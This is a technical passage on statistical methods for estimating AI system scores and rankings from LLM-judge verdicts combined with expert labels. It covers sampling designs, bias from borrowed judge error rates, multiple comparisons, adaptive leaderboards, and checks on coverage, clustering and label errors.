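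A single tuned weight narrowed the intervals, compared with labels alone, by about 10% on Seahorse's summaries, 20% on attributed question answering and 25% on galaxy images. At best, the stratified method added ten percentage points to each of these reductions. Unequal allocation accounted for much of that gain on the galaxy images and less of it on the text tasks. Fisch and colleagues read from their Seahorse plot that the stratified method with 300 labels matched about 600 labels alone. That would require an interval 29% narrower, but the 20% they quote corresponds to about 470 labels.

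Liu and colleagues tested the two steps separately and found that the first, stratifying by score, was far more reliable. Their reference design sampled proportionally from ten score strata and made no correction afterwards. A simple random sample of the same size had more than twice this design's mean squared error for at least ten of 19 question-answering systems. Shifting labels towards the strata where the judge seemed least certain reduced the error further for 13 of the 19, but the effects ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase.

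In the worst case, the judge scored one system's answers in the top stratum at almost 1, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. Human raters accepted only 77% of those answers, so the stratum still contributed much uncertainty. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

Liu and colleagues got better results with a compromise, sampling a fifth of the labels in proportion to stratum size and only the rest according to the judge's uncertainty. The error fell for 17 of the 19 systems, and the largest increase was 25% instead of 72%. On eight tests with human preferences, the compromise changed the error by between −8% and +1%.

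### Learning the allocation from a pilot

The evaluator could use those first labels, rather than the judge's confidence, to find where the experts' labels vary most. But each stratum then has only a few labels from which to estimate its variability, and reusing the pilot labels in the final average can bias it. If a stratum happens to show no failures in the pilot, it looks uniform and gets few further labels, so the pilot keeps a large weight in the stratum's average. If the pilot happens to show more failures than is typical of the stratum, the stratum gets more labels, which reduce the pilot's weight.

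In the tests by Liu and colleagues, allocation learned from the pilot had a larger error than the compromise design for all 19 systems. Its average bias was up to 1.8 points, and its 95% intervals covered the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Averaging the learned allocation with the judge-based one reduced the error for 17 systems, but coverage still fell as low as 88%. On the preference tests, this mixture helped in only one of eight cases.

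An unbiased alternative is to use the pilot labels only for the pilot outputs, and the later labels only to estimate the remaining outputs. With proportional allocation, this raised the mean squared error by about 19%, because it gives the pilot labels too little weight. Labels from an earlier, similar evaluation are a better guide to allocation, since they can't bias the new estimate.

### Choosing individual outputs

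*Active* methods give each output its own chance, π, of being labelled. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, average the same kind of corrected label as design-based supervised learning, with the verdict v as the prediction. An output with an expert label y counts as v + (y − v)/π, and any other output counts as v. Dividing by π is called *inverse-probability weighting*. If an output had a 1 in 20 chance, its gap counts 20 times, standing in for similar outputs that the experts didn't see. Over repeated draws, the gap appears with probability π and counts 1/π times, so it contributes y − v on average and the estimate is unbiased. The variance is

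{Var(y) + average of (y − v)² (1/π − 1)} / N.

For a fixed number of labels, this is smallest when π is proportional to the gap's typical size, measured as the square root of its expected square. The experts should therefore mostly label outputs that the judge is likely to get wrong. For a yes-or-no judge that reports a probability p, Zrnic and Candès measure the uncertainty as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. For other scores, they train a separate model to predict the judge's error, using data that the judge wasn't trained on. In experiments on opinion polls, census records and proteins, the method at best saved 80% or more of the labels that a sample without predictions would have needed. That saving includes the benefit of using predictions at all, as well as the benefit of choosing which outputs to label.

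An output on which the judge is confident and wrong has a small chance of being labelled, but if experts do label it, the large gap between their label and the judge's gets a large weight. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can therefore make estimates noisy and intervals wide, and proposes a sampling rule to guard against this.

*Confidence-driven inference* gets its uncertainty score by asking the judge how sure it is. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025) trained a model, as human labels arrived, to predict GPT-4o's error from its stated confidence. They used these predictions, rather than the stated confidence itself, to set each later output's chance of getting a human label. They report that the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels in studies of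 politeness, climate headlines and political bias.

The largest gains were for regression coefficients and odds ratios. Two of the five targets were simple shares, as a model's true score is. With 500 labels, the effective sample size grew by 30% for the share of left-leaning articles and by 64% for the share of right-leaning ones. An untuned estimator with random labelling increased it by 21% and 61%, so choosing the outputs added little. Gligorić and colleagues also caution that badly chosen sampling probabilities can make the estimate worse than one from human labels alone, even when the judge's weight is tuned.

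Angelopoulos and colleagues combined active selection with the budget problem. Their rule raises the chance of labelling an output in proportion to the expected error, up to a threshold above which the experts label every output. To estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena to within about five points, the rule needed roughly 40% of the budget that "expert" ratings alone would require. The "expert" in that test was a majority vote of ten ratings by Gemini 1.5 Flash, the automated judge was a small model trained to imitate that vote, and the settings came from comparisons of other models. On attributed question answering, where humans provided the labels, the active rule and the best fixed labelling rate both beat using labels alone, but the active rule was only slightly better than the fixed rate.

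The comparison by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The robust active method had a smaller error than proportional sampling from ten score strata for only four of the 19 question-answering systems, although it had a smaller error than its own version with uniform sampling for 18. A version of the original active method had a smaller error than the stratified sample for seven. The robust method also controls the number of labels only on average, and it exceeded its budget in about 48% of runs.

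An evaluator without past labels from a similar task should therefore start by dividing the judge's scores into five to ten ranges, or fewer if the budget is small, and sampling from each range in proportion to the number of outputs in it. If failures are rare, it makes sense to sample the flagged outputs more heavily while keeping a substantial share of the labels for the rest.

### Ignorance and disagreement

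A judge's assessment of an output can be uncertain because of limited information about what experts would say, or because experts would disagree. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with a small Bayesian model. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide. The model gives that prediction the weight of a number of imaginary labels, and estimates that number from real labels. Collecting more labels reduces the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

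The method was tested on 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human opinions on whether one sentence follows from the other. Labelling the tenth of pairs with the highest estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing pairs by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did almost as well, removing 14.3 units of error compared with 15.0. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the model had little information to use except the number of labels.

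Lail also found that the judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Asked to predict rolls of a weighted die, GPT-5.6 Terra gave an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the die, and 15 when the description nearly determined the answer. Confidence scores did track accuracy in the study by Gligorić and colleagues, so an evaluator has to check whether they do for each judge and task.

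Lail is designed to learn the experts' opinion of each output, which suits an evaluator who wants to correct particular verdicts. For an average score, disagreement among the experts also matters, because the outputs they disagree on need more labels to average out the noise. The sampling rules for a true score therefore use the total expected gap between the expert label and the automated verdict, whatever its cause.

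## Comparing two or more systems

Many evaluations are run to choose between systems, such as the old and new versions of a model. It is better to run both systems on the same prompts, have the experts label both outputs, and estimate the average difference directly. This gives a more precise estimate than estimating each true score separately and subtracting.

### Pairing the outputs

Call the model in the running example system A, and suppose a newer system, B, answers the same 200 prompts. The experts now give 400 labels:

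| | B good | B bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| A bad | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

B leads by five points, 0.75 to 0.70. If the systems had answered different prompts, the variances of the two averages would add, and the standard error of the lead would be √[(0.21 + 0.1875) / 200], or 4.5 points. Using the same prompts reduces the standard error, because a batch with many hard prompts lowers both scores and the effect partly cancels in the difference. Let d be B's label minus A's label on the same prompt. It is +1 on 30 prompts, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 150, so its variance is 50/200 − 0.05² = 0.2475 and the standard error of the lead is 3.5 points. With different prompts, the same precision would take about 320 labels per system.

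The tuned difference estimator works on these differences just as it does on single labels. Let w be B's verdict minus A's verdict on the same prompt. Then

estimated lead = d̄ + λ(W̄ − w̄),

where d̄ and w̄ are averages over the 200 labelled prompts and W̄ is the average of w over, say, 10,000 prompts that both systems answered.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 on both systems, and its errors on the two answers are independent. The squared correlation between d and w is then 0.19, compared with 0.28 for A's labels and verdicts. The judge helps less because pairing has already removed some of the variation the judge could have predicted, and because w contains the judge's errors on both outputs. The standard error falls only from 3.5 to 3.2 points. It would fall further if the judge tended to make the same error on both answers to a prompt, since those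 errors would cancel.

The 95% interval for a five-point lead then runs from about −1 to 11 points, so 200 prompts are too few to establish that B is better. With an estimated lead of that size, the interval would exclude zero only with about 310 or more labelled prompts.

### Borrowing error rates from another system

An evaluator who already has labels for A may hope to avoid labelling B. The shortcut is to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A and use them to correct its pass rates on both systems. In the Rogan–Gladen formula, most terms then cancel:

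estimated lead = (B's pass rate − A's pass rate) / J.

The potential saving is large. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the variance of this estimate as

Var(w) / (N J²) + (gap in pass rates)² × [s(1 − s)/n₁ + c(1 − c)/n₀] / J⁴.

Uncertainty about the error rates affects only the second term, which is tiny when the pass rates are close. If B's true lead is five points and the judge's error rates are the same on both systems, 200 labels on A give a standard error of 1.3 points. To get the same standard error by labelling both systems, the evaluator would need about 1,160 prompts, or over 2,300 labels.

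Now suppose that both systems truly score 0.70 and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.60 on A and only 0.50 on B. Perhaps B writes more fluently, so its bad answers are harder to spot. The judge passes 0.63 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 75% of A's outputs and 0.63 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 78% of B's. With A's error rates, the corrected scores are

A: (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.70
B: (0.78 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.76.

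The correction has turned a false three-point lead into a false six-point lead. The variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points, so the evaluator would confidently report that B is better. More verdicts, or more labels on A, would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

Fiedler gives the general formula for the bias in B's score:

bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J,

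where each difference is B's rate minus A's, θ is B's true score and J is measured on A. In the example this is (0.30 × 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.06.

A better estimator can't avoid the division by J. Fiedler shows that when system A has labels and system B has only verdicts, the tuned difference estimator needs a weight of 1/J to be unbiased, even if the error rates are the same on both systems. With that weight, it is the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

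### A comparison that pointed the wrong way

Fiedler first simulated two systems with a true gap of five points. When J was 0.3 for both, the raw pass rates understated this gap as 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. Correcting the pass rates with borrowed error rates gave intervals with too little coverage, even when J was moderate and differed between the systems by only 0.05. When the difference reached 0.3, this correction had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected verdicts. The tuned estimator, which used labels from both systems, had coverage close to 95% throughout.

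The second test used real answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The exam's answer key took the place of expert labels. The judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The labels came from a random third of the questions. In the table, "borrowed" means that the judge's error rates came from Qwen's answers alone. The tuned estimator used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. All leads are Gemma's over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

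| Subject | J on Gemma / Qwen | True lead | Raw verdicts | Borrowed rates (95% interval) | Tuned (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Maths | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

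In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge passed only 75% of its correct answers and 99% of Qwen's, which put Gemma 12.7 points behind in the raw scores. The borrowed correction divided that gap by Qwen's J of 0.38, which widened it to 33 points, with an interval far from zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

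In biology, the tuned estimate favoured the right system but overstated its lead, and the interval did not contain the true value. The cause was probably an unlucky split. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave almost the same overestimate from the same labels, and when J is this low the tuned estimate depends mostly on the labelled questions.

The test may be harsher than ordinary judging. A model can reach the right letter through bad reasoning, so some of the judge's "errors" may have been fair criticism, which would make J look lower than it should. The direction of the mistake is still a serious warning, because a reader could not detect the problem from the borrowed estimate or its interval.

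Fiedler proposes checking J and the difference in J between the systems, with an interval for each. In biology, these checks clearly indicated a problem. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the borrowed correction still falsely showed Qwen ahead with high confidence. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for borrowing a correction.

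A judge can have the same J on two systems and still bias the comparison between them. Suppose the judge is more lenient towards B, with a sensitivity of 1.00 on B and 0.90 on A, and a specificity of 0.50 on B and 0.60 on A. J is 0.50 on both systems, but the bias formula gives (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10) / 0.50, or 20 points. When Gemma 4 31B judged maths, J differed by only 0.03, but sensitivity was four points lower on Gemma 3's answers. By the formula, that produces a bias of about five points, which is most of the six-point error in the borrowed estimate. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, or test the bias directly.

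### When reuse is justified

Lee and colleagues argue for reusing expert labels, because teams often collect them once while new outputs keep arriving in batches of varying quality. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid across these batches as long as the judge's error rates stay fixed, which is most plausible when the batches come from the same system. Outputs from two different systems are more likely to differ in length and style, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge can change a judge's behaviour. Their evidence doesn't settle whether error rates measured on one system apply to another, because their simulation of changing quality held the error rates fixed by design and their Chatbot Arena tests measured them separately for each model.

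In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use one system's data to fit a curve that predicts the expert label from the judge's score. For every other system, they label a small sample and test whether the average label minus the average prediction is zero. If the system passes, the evaluator reuses the curve. If it fails, the evaluator either collects more labels to fit a new curve or reports no score. This tests the bias directly, so it can detect leniency that J can miss.

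A test of the check used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with labels from GPT-5 in place of expert labels. The curve carried over to a clone of the original system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose quality it overstated by 0.31. With labels for 5% of the outputs, the method ordered 99% of the pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost. However, four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system, which was presumably easy to place last.

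A failure of 0.31 is easy to detect, but the biases that decide close comparisons are much smaller. With 25 labels on B, the check can detect only biases of about 18 points or more. Detecting the six-point bias in the example would take about 220 labels, which would be enough to estimate B's score without borrowing anything.

The judge should therefore pass the check only if the whole interval for the bias lies within a margin smaller than the lead the evaluator wants to claim; finding no significant bias is not enough. Such a check takes a lot of work for a single comparison but may be worthwhile for a team that compares dozens of similar versions. The team could check the judge thoroughly on several versions and reuse the judge's error rates for the rest, repeating the check when the style of the outputs changes.

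### Three versions of a search engine

In search, experts label single results, but the score is calculated for a whole query. *Precision@4*, for example, is the share of the top four results that are relevant. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts the tuned difference estimator to such scores. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and the method uses these probabilities to average the query's score over every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results. It considers only the results shown, so four results have 16 patterns, whereas a catalogue of millions of documents would have too many to compute.

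For Precision@4, that average is the mean of the four probabilities, so the more elaborate calculation is needed only for more complicated scores. Each query should count as one observation, so 30 queries with four labelled results each give 30 observations, not 120. Labels from the same query aren't independent, because some queries are harder than others.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a test on ESCI, a public collection of shopping searches. With 30 labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would give on their own. Those verdicts cost $946, but verdicts on 3,000 queries, which would have cost about $47, gave nearly the same precision. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku cut the standard error to 3.86 for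 $79.

The method then ranked three variants of a production search system, using 8,400 judge verdicts and 100 labels that took experts two hours to produce. An A/B test, which shows different variants to different customers, confirmed the ranking. The winning variant raised daily sales by 4.07% and the click-through rate by 5.71%.

This is encouraging because the outcome was real customer behaviour, but it is only one ranking, and a random guess would put three variants in the right order one time in six. Divekar also reports that the judge alone couldn't separate the variants, and attributes this to an upward bias that raised all three scores by similar amounts. But an exactly equal bias would cancel in the comparison. A low J is a more likely explanation, since it shrinks every measured gap between systems.

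### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of systems takes three comparisons for three systems and 45 for ten. If all ten were equally good, an evaluator using ordinary 95% intervals would find about two false leads on average. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, each interval then extends 3.26 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. In the paired example, the evaluator would need about 870 labelled prompts instead of 310 for the interval around a five-point lead to exclude zero. An evaluator who only wants to compare nine candidates with the current system makes nine comparisons, so 2.77 standard errors are enough.

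Bonferroni is slightly wasteful because the comparisons overlap. If system A's score happens to come out too high, A looks too good in all nine of its comparisons at once. A sharper method takes this into account:

1. Estimate how the errors in all the scores vary together.
2. Simulate many sets of errors with that pattern.
3. In each set, find the largest gap between any two systems, measured in standard errors.
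4. Use the 95th percentile of those largest gaps as the multiplier for every interval.

For ten independent and equally precise scores, a multiplier of 3.16 makes all 45 intervals cover their true values at once in about 95% of repetitions.

These intervals also give each system a range of possible ranks. If three of the other nine systems are clearly better and five are clearly worse, the system must rank fourth or fifth. These ranges can be very wide. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

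### Rankings from adaptively chosen votes

Leaderboards often choose which models to compare next on the basis of earlier votes, for example by concentrating on the current leaders. This saves votes, but it can distort the ranking. Many leaderboards use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

Real preferences never fit this exactly, so the best-fitting strengths depend on which pairs receive the most votes. If the platform changes how it chooses pairs, the ranking can change even when everyone's preferences stay the same.

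*PP-Rank*, a method Sargent and colleagues published in November 2026, corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting, which makes votes on rarely chosen pairs count for more. It then adds the judge's predicted votes on prompts without human votes and corrects those predictions using the human votes, as the tuned difference estimator does. Every pair must keep some minimum chance of selection. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance shrinks to zero while votes on it remain unpredictable, no well-behaved estimator of its win probability can improve at the usual rate.

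They tested the method on ten models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 extra prompts that only the judge rated. The table shows how often each approach correctly identified the best model and ruled out the other nine.

| Votes and method | Best model identified |
|---|---|
| Pairs chosen at random, votes only | 38% |
| Pairs chosen adaptively, votes only | 52% |
| Pairs chosen adaptively, votes and judge | 74% |

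In a related test in which the platform favoured the current leaders, adding the judge cut the mean squared error of the strengths by 36%. For at least one of the 45 pairs in that test, the 90% intervals from the ordinary tuned estimator, which ignores how the platform chose the pairs, never contained the true difference. The lowest coverage for PP-Rank was 88%.

A platform can also use the extra precision to run expensive models less often. In a simulation with four models at very different prices, this cut costs by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and almost nothing with a useless one.

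The "votes" in the ten-model test came from a reward model, a program that scores answers, and a judge can probably predict its votes more easily than a person's. A 36% cut in error corresponds to a squared correlation of about 0.36 between the judge's predictions and the votes. In Xu and Sun's data on real arena votes for one model, the squared correlation was about 0.03, so the gain from the judge may be much smaller on a real leaderboard. The evidence for the weighting is still strong, because adaptive selection causes the same problem whether the votes come from people or a reward model.

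### Ranking without expert labels

Ranking systems is easier than scoring them in one respect, because it may need no expert labels. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a system with true score θ has a pass rate of (1 − c) + Jθ. If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on every system, a higher true score always means a higher pass rate, so the pass rates put the systems in the correct order even if they are all wrong as scores. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and also proves that it fails with three or more grades.

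For example, suppose a judge grades outputs from 1 to 3. It gives every output of system X a 2, and it gives system Y a 1 on 40% of outputs, a 2 on 20% and a 3 on 40%. Both systems average 2. If the judge marks a third of truly top answers down to 2 and makes no other errors, then 60% of Y's answers deserved a 3, and Y's true average is 2.2. If it instead marks a third of truly bottom answers up to 2, Y's true average is 1.8. X's true average is 2 in both cases. Both error patterns produce the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts could not show which system is better.

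Vossler and colleagues therefore put priors on the judges' error rates and on how much those rates vary between systems. The resulting intervals for each system's rank include uncertainty about the judges as well as sampling error. They tested the method on 19 models with two deliberately weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and compared it with prediction-powered rankings that used labels for 5% or 10% of the questions. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained a model's true rank. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and Omni-MATH contains olympiad problems.

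| Test | Judges only, sampling error only | Judges only, Bayesian | 5% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 89% | 89% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% | 90% | 90% |

The Bayesian intervals contained the true ranks much more often than the usual intervals did, but on Omni-MATH they did so much less often than intervals based on labels. The Omni-MATH comparison is less reliable because its "true" ranks came from the same judges, which graded the answers again with access to a reference solution.

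On GPQA, however, the Bayesian ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ranking, compared with 0.77 for the ranking with 5% labels. Simply averaging the judges' scores also gave 0.92. A small labelled sample removes the judges' bias but adds sampling error, which can distort the ranking more than the bias did. On Omni-MATH, the Bayesian ranking and the one with 5% labels both had a correlation of 0.79.

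Without labels, however, the result depends on the prior. The chosen prior requires the judges to favour better answers. With a looser prior, the estimates sometimes implied that the judges preferred bad answers, and the ranking on MMLU-Pro was nearly reversed, with a correlation of −0.89. When Vossler and colleagues let the judges' error rates vary more between systems, rankings on GPQA barely changed, but on MMLU-Pro the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77.

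A judge that is better than chance can still rank two close models in the wrong order. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge gave pass-or-fail verdicts, but its error rates differed between the models, and the weaker model had the higher pass rate. An evaluator with many candidates can use the judge alone to discard the clearly worse ones and save the expert labels for paired comparisons of the few that remain.

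## Checking the estimate and reporting it

Even when a combined estimate uses the right formula, its interval can be too narrow, or it can describe outputs that the system no longer produces. Five checks catch the usual causes. An evaluator can test coverage before paying for new labels, run the next three checks once the labels are in, and continue the last for as long as anyone relies on the estimate.

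| Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Coverage | On fully labelled data, 95% intervals contain the known average clearly less than 95% of the time |
| Small counts | A stratum or a cell of the paired table is empty or nearly empty |
| Several outputs per prompt | The interval widens when whole prompts are resampled |
| Expert error | Two experts often disagree about the same output |
| Change over time | The judge's verdicts on old outputs shift, or its gap from the experts on new ones does |

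### Testing coverage on labelled data

The coverage test needs a set in which every output already has an expert label and a judge verdict, such as 2,000 outputs from an earlier evaluation. The evaluator pretends that most of the labels are missing:

1. Calculate the average label of the whole set and treat it as the true score.
2. Draw 200 outputs to act as the paired sample and 10,000 to act as the large set, both with replacement, and ignore the labels of the large set.
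3. Run the whole procedure, including any choice of weight or strata, and record whether the interval contains the true score.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

A sound procedure should give coverage between about 93.6% and 96.4%. Drawing with replacement keeps the test from being too easy, which happened with the question-answering systems, where the sample was 300 of only 1,000 labels.

Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, ran a similar test on differences in success rate between AI agents, using expert labels for web agents and automated test results for coding agents. For both, the tuned estimator's 95% intervals contained the true difference about 90% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94% with 80 or 160. Part of the shortfall comes from tuning the weight on the same labels used for the estimate. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with the slightly larger one from Student's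 t-distribution, which allows for a variance estimated from few labels, raised coverage at 20 web tasks from 89.8% to 91.5%. Intervals from the judge alone contained the true difference in only 77% of the web comparisons and 80% of the coding ones.

An evaluator without a fully labelled set can simulate one from the paired table, drawing outputs of the four kinds with probabilities 0.63, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.18. This reveals problems caused by small samples. It can't reveal problems caused by dependent outputs or mistaken experts, because the simulated outputs are independent and their expert labels are treated as correct.

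### When a group contains no failures

In the earlier example of rare dangerous outputs, the judge flagged 3% of outputs, and experts labelled 61 flagged and 139 unflagged ones. About 87% of the time, the experts would find no dangerous outputs among the 139, so the usual formula would give a variance of zero for that stratum.

The *exact*, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains the failure rates that are compatible with the data. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in 139 outputs is (1 − p)¹³⁹. This falls to 2.5% when p is 2.6%, so 2.6% is the upper limit. The table compares other methods.

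| Method | 95% interval for the unflagged failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0 to 0 |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 |
| Exact | 0 to 2.6% |
| Wilson | 0 to 2.7% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 0.02% to 2.6% |
| Beta posterior, half a success and half a failure added | 0 to 1.8% |
| Log-odds, half added to each count | 0.02% to 5.4% |

The *Wilson* interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed rate. The log-odds method calculates a symmetric interval for log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value, and converts the endpoints back to rates, so the interval always stays between 0 and 1. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking models, uses the log-odds method for the probability that one model beats another. If a count is zero, the log-odds are infinite, so the evaluator has to add something to the counts first, and the resulting interval is very wide.

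Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared most of these methods on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage. Wilson intervals and flat-prior Beta intervals stayed close to their target coverage, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. The main simulations drew the true scores from the flat distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which favours that method. When the distribution and the prior differed, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the normal formula.

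The GLIDE documentation suggests normal intervals from about 100 labels and offers a bootstrap for smaller samples. Neither rule helps here, because the count in the rarest group matters more than the total of 139 labels, and resampling those labels can never produce a failure that they don't contain.

To get an interval for the overall failure rate, the evaluator can draw each stratum's rate from its Beta posterior and weight the two rates by 3% and 97%. If 18 of the 61 flagged outputs are dangerous and the prior adds half a case to each count, the interval runs from about 0.65% to 2.7%, compared with 0.54% to 1.23% from the normal formula. The report has to name the prior because it also affects the estimate. The plain stratified estimate is 0.89%, but the posterior mean is 1.2% with this prior and 1.6% with a flat one.

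None of this makes much difference to the main running example, where the smallest cell has 14 outputs. On the log-odds scale, the tuned estimate's interval is 0.654 to 0.762 instead of 0.657 to 0.765.

### Several outputs per prompt

Suppose the 200 labelled outputs were five answers to each of 40 prompts. As with search results for the same query, these answers aren't independent, so 200 of them give less information than 200 answers to different prompts. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which the variance grows:

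design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation.

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt, and the *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. For the combined estimate, the relevant variance is that of y − λv, the label minus the weighted verdict. If the intraclass correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error then rises from 0.028 to about 0.041, the interval becomes 0.631 to 0.791, and the effective sample size falls from 276 labels to about 125.

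To get an interval for the estimate, the evaluator draws 40 prompts with replacement, keeps every label and verdict that belongs to each, and recalculates the estimate and its weight. After repeating this 2,000 times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. Any other answers to the same prompts in the large set have to stay with their prompt too.

*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) gives a formula that needs no resampling. It adds up the errors within each group and measures how much these sums vary between groups. The method also uses these sums to set the judge's weight, and it works when experts have labelled only some of a group's outputs. When it was applied to television news, where software identified politicians on screen, its intervals could reach 95% coverage, compared with less than 60% for the ordinary tuned estimator.

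The damage can be severe. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 maths problems from templates that each generate many variants. The sets had the same mix of difficulty and differed only in how many templates they used.

| Templates × variants | Actual standard error (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, whole templates resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
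| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so its width did not reveal the problem. Resampling whole groups works well with 50 groups but poorly with 10. In a separate test with 40 coding tasks, it gave 53% coverage when the tasks came from two software repositories and 0% when they came from one, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from a single repository.

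With so few groups, the evaluator has to take the intraclass correlation from earlier results and multiply the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests, this brought coverage on the concentrated sets to between 93% and 98%. The correlation was about 0.74 for the maths templates and 0.04 for the repositories, so there is no safe default value.

Different prompts can be dependent too. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning and finds that the effective sample size falls. An evaluator whose prompts came from a few customers or documents should resample the customers or documents instead of individual prompts.

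### Errors in the expert labels

The true score has so far meant the average expert label. A reader may care more about the decision that a careful panel would reach, and a single expert will sometimes miss it. If experts mislabel a share e of good outputs and the same share of bad ones, then

average label = θ(1 − e) + (1 − θ)e.

If experts mislabel 5% of passes and 5% of failures, a true score of 0.70 appears as 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68. Combining the labels with a judge does not remove this error, because every method in the earlier sections corrects the judge towards the labels. More labels only narrow the interval around 0.68. The error distorts low failure rates much more, and a true failure rate of 1% would appear as 5.9%.

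Having two experts label the same outputs independently gives an estimate of their error rate, e. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens on 2e(1 − e) of outputs, or 9.5% when e is 5%. In the web-agent data that Jiapeng Li used, two experts agreed on 89.3% of 84 doubly labelled cases. By this formula, each was wrong about 5.7% of the time. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, the true rate is higher, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

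Taking the majority of three labels reduces a 5% error rate to 0.7%, and the true 0.70 then appears as 0.697. *Adjudication* gives the same result with about 2.1 labels per output instead of 3. A third expert labels only the outputs on which the first two disagree, since a third vote can't change the result when they agree. If this still requires too many labels, the evaluator can adjudicate a random subset and use it to correct the rest, as in the method described earlier for noisy human labels.

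Disagreement between the judge and the label can help locate label errors. Jiapeng Li had GPT-5.5 review 489 code changes whose labels came from automated tests. It disagreed with the label for 23% of the failing changes that most judges had accepted and 49% of the passing changes that most had rejected, but for only 3% of cases where the judges and tests all agreed. GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, which are also language models, so these figures don't show how often the tests were wrong, but they suggest that human review would be worthwhile where judges and tests disagree.

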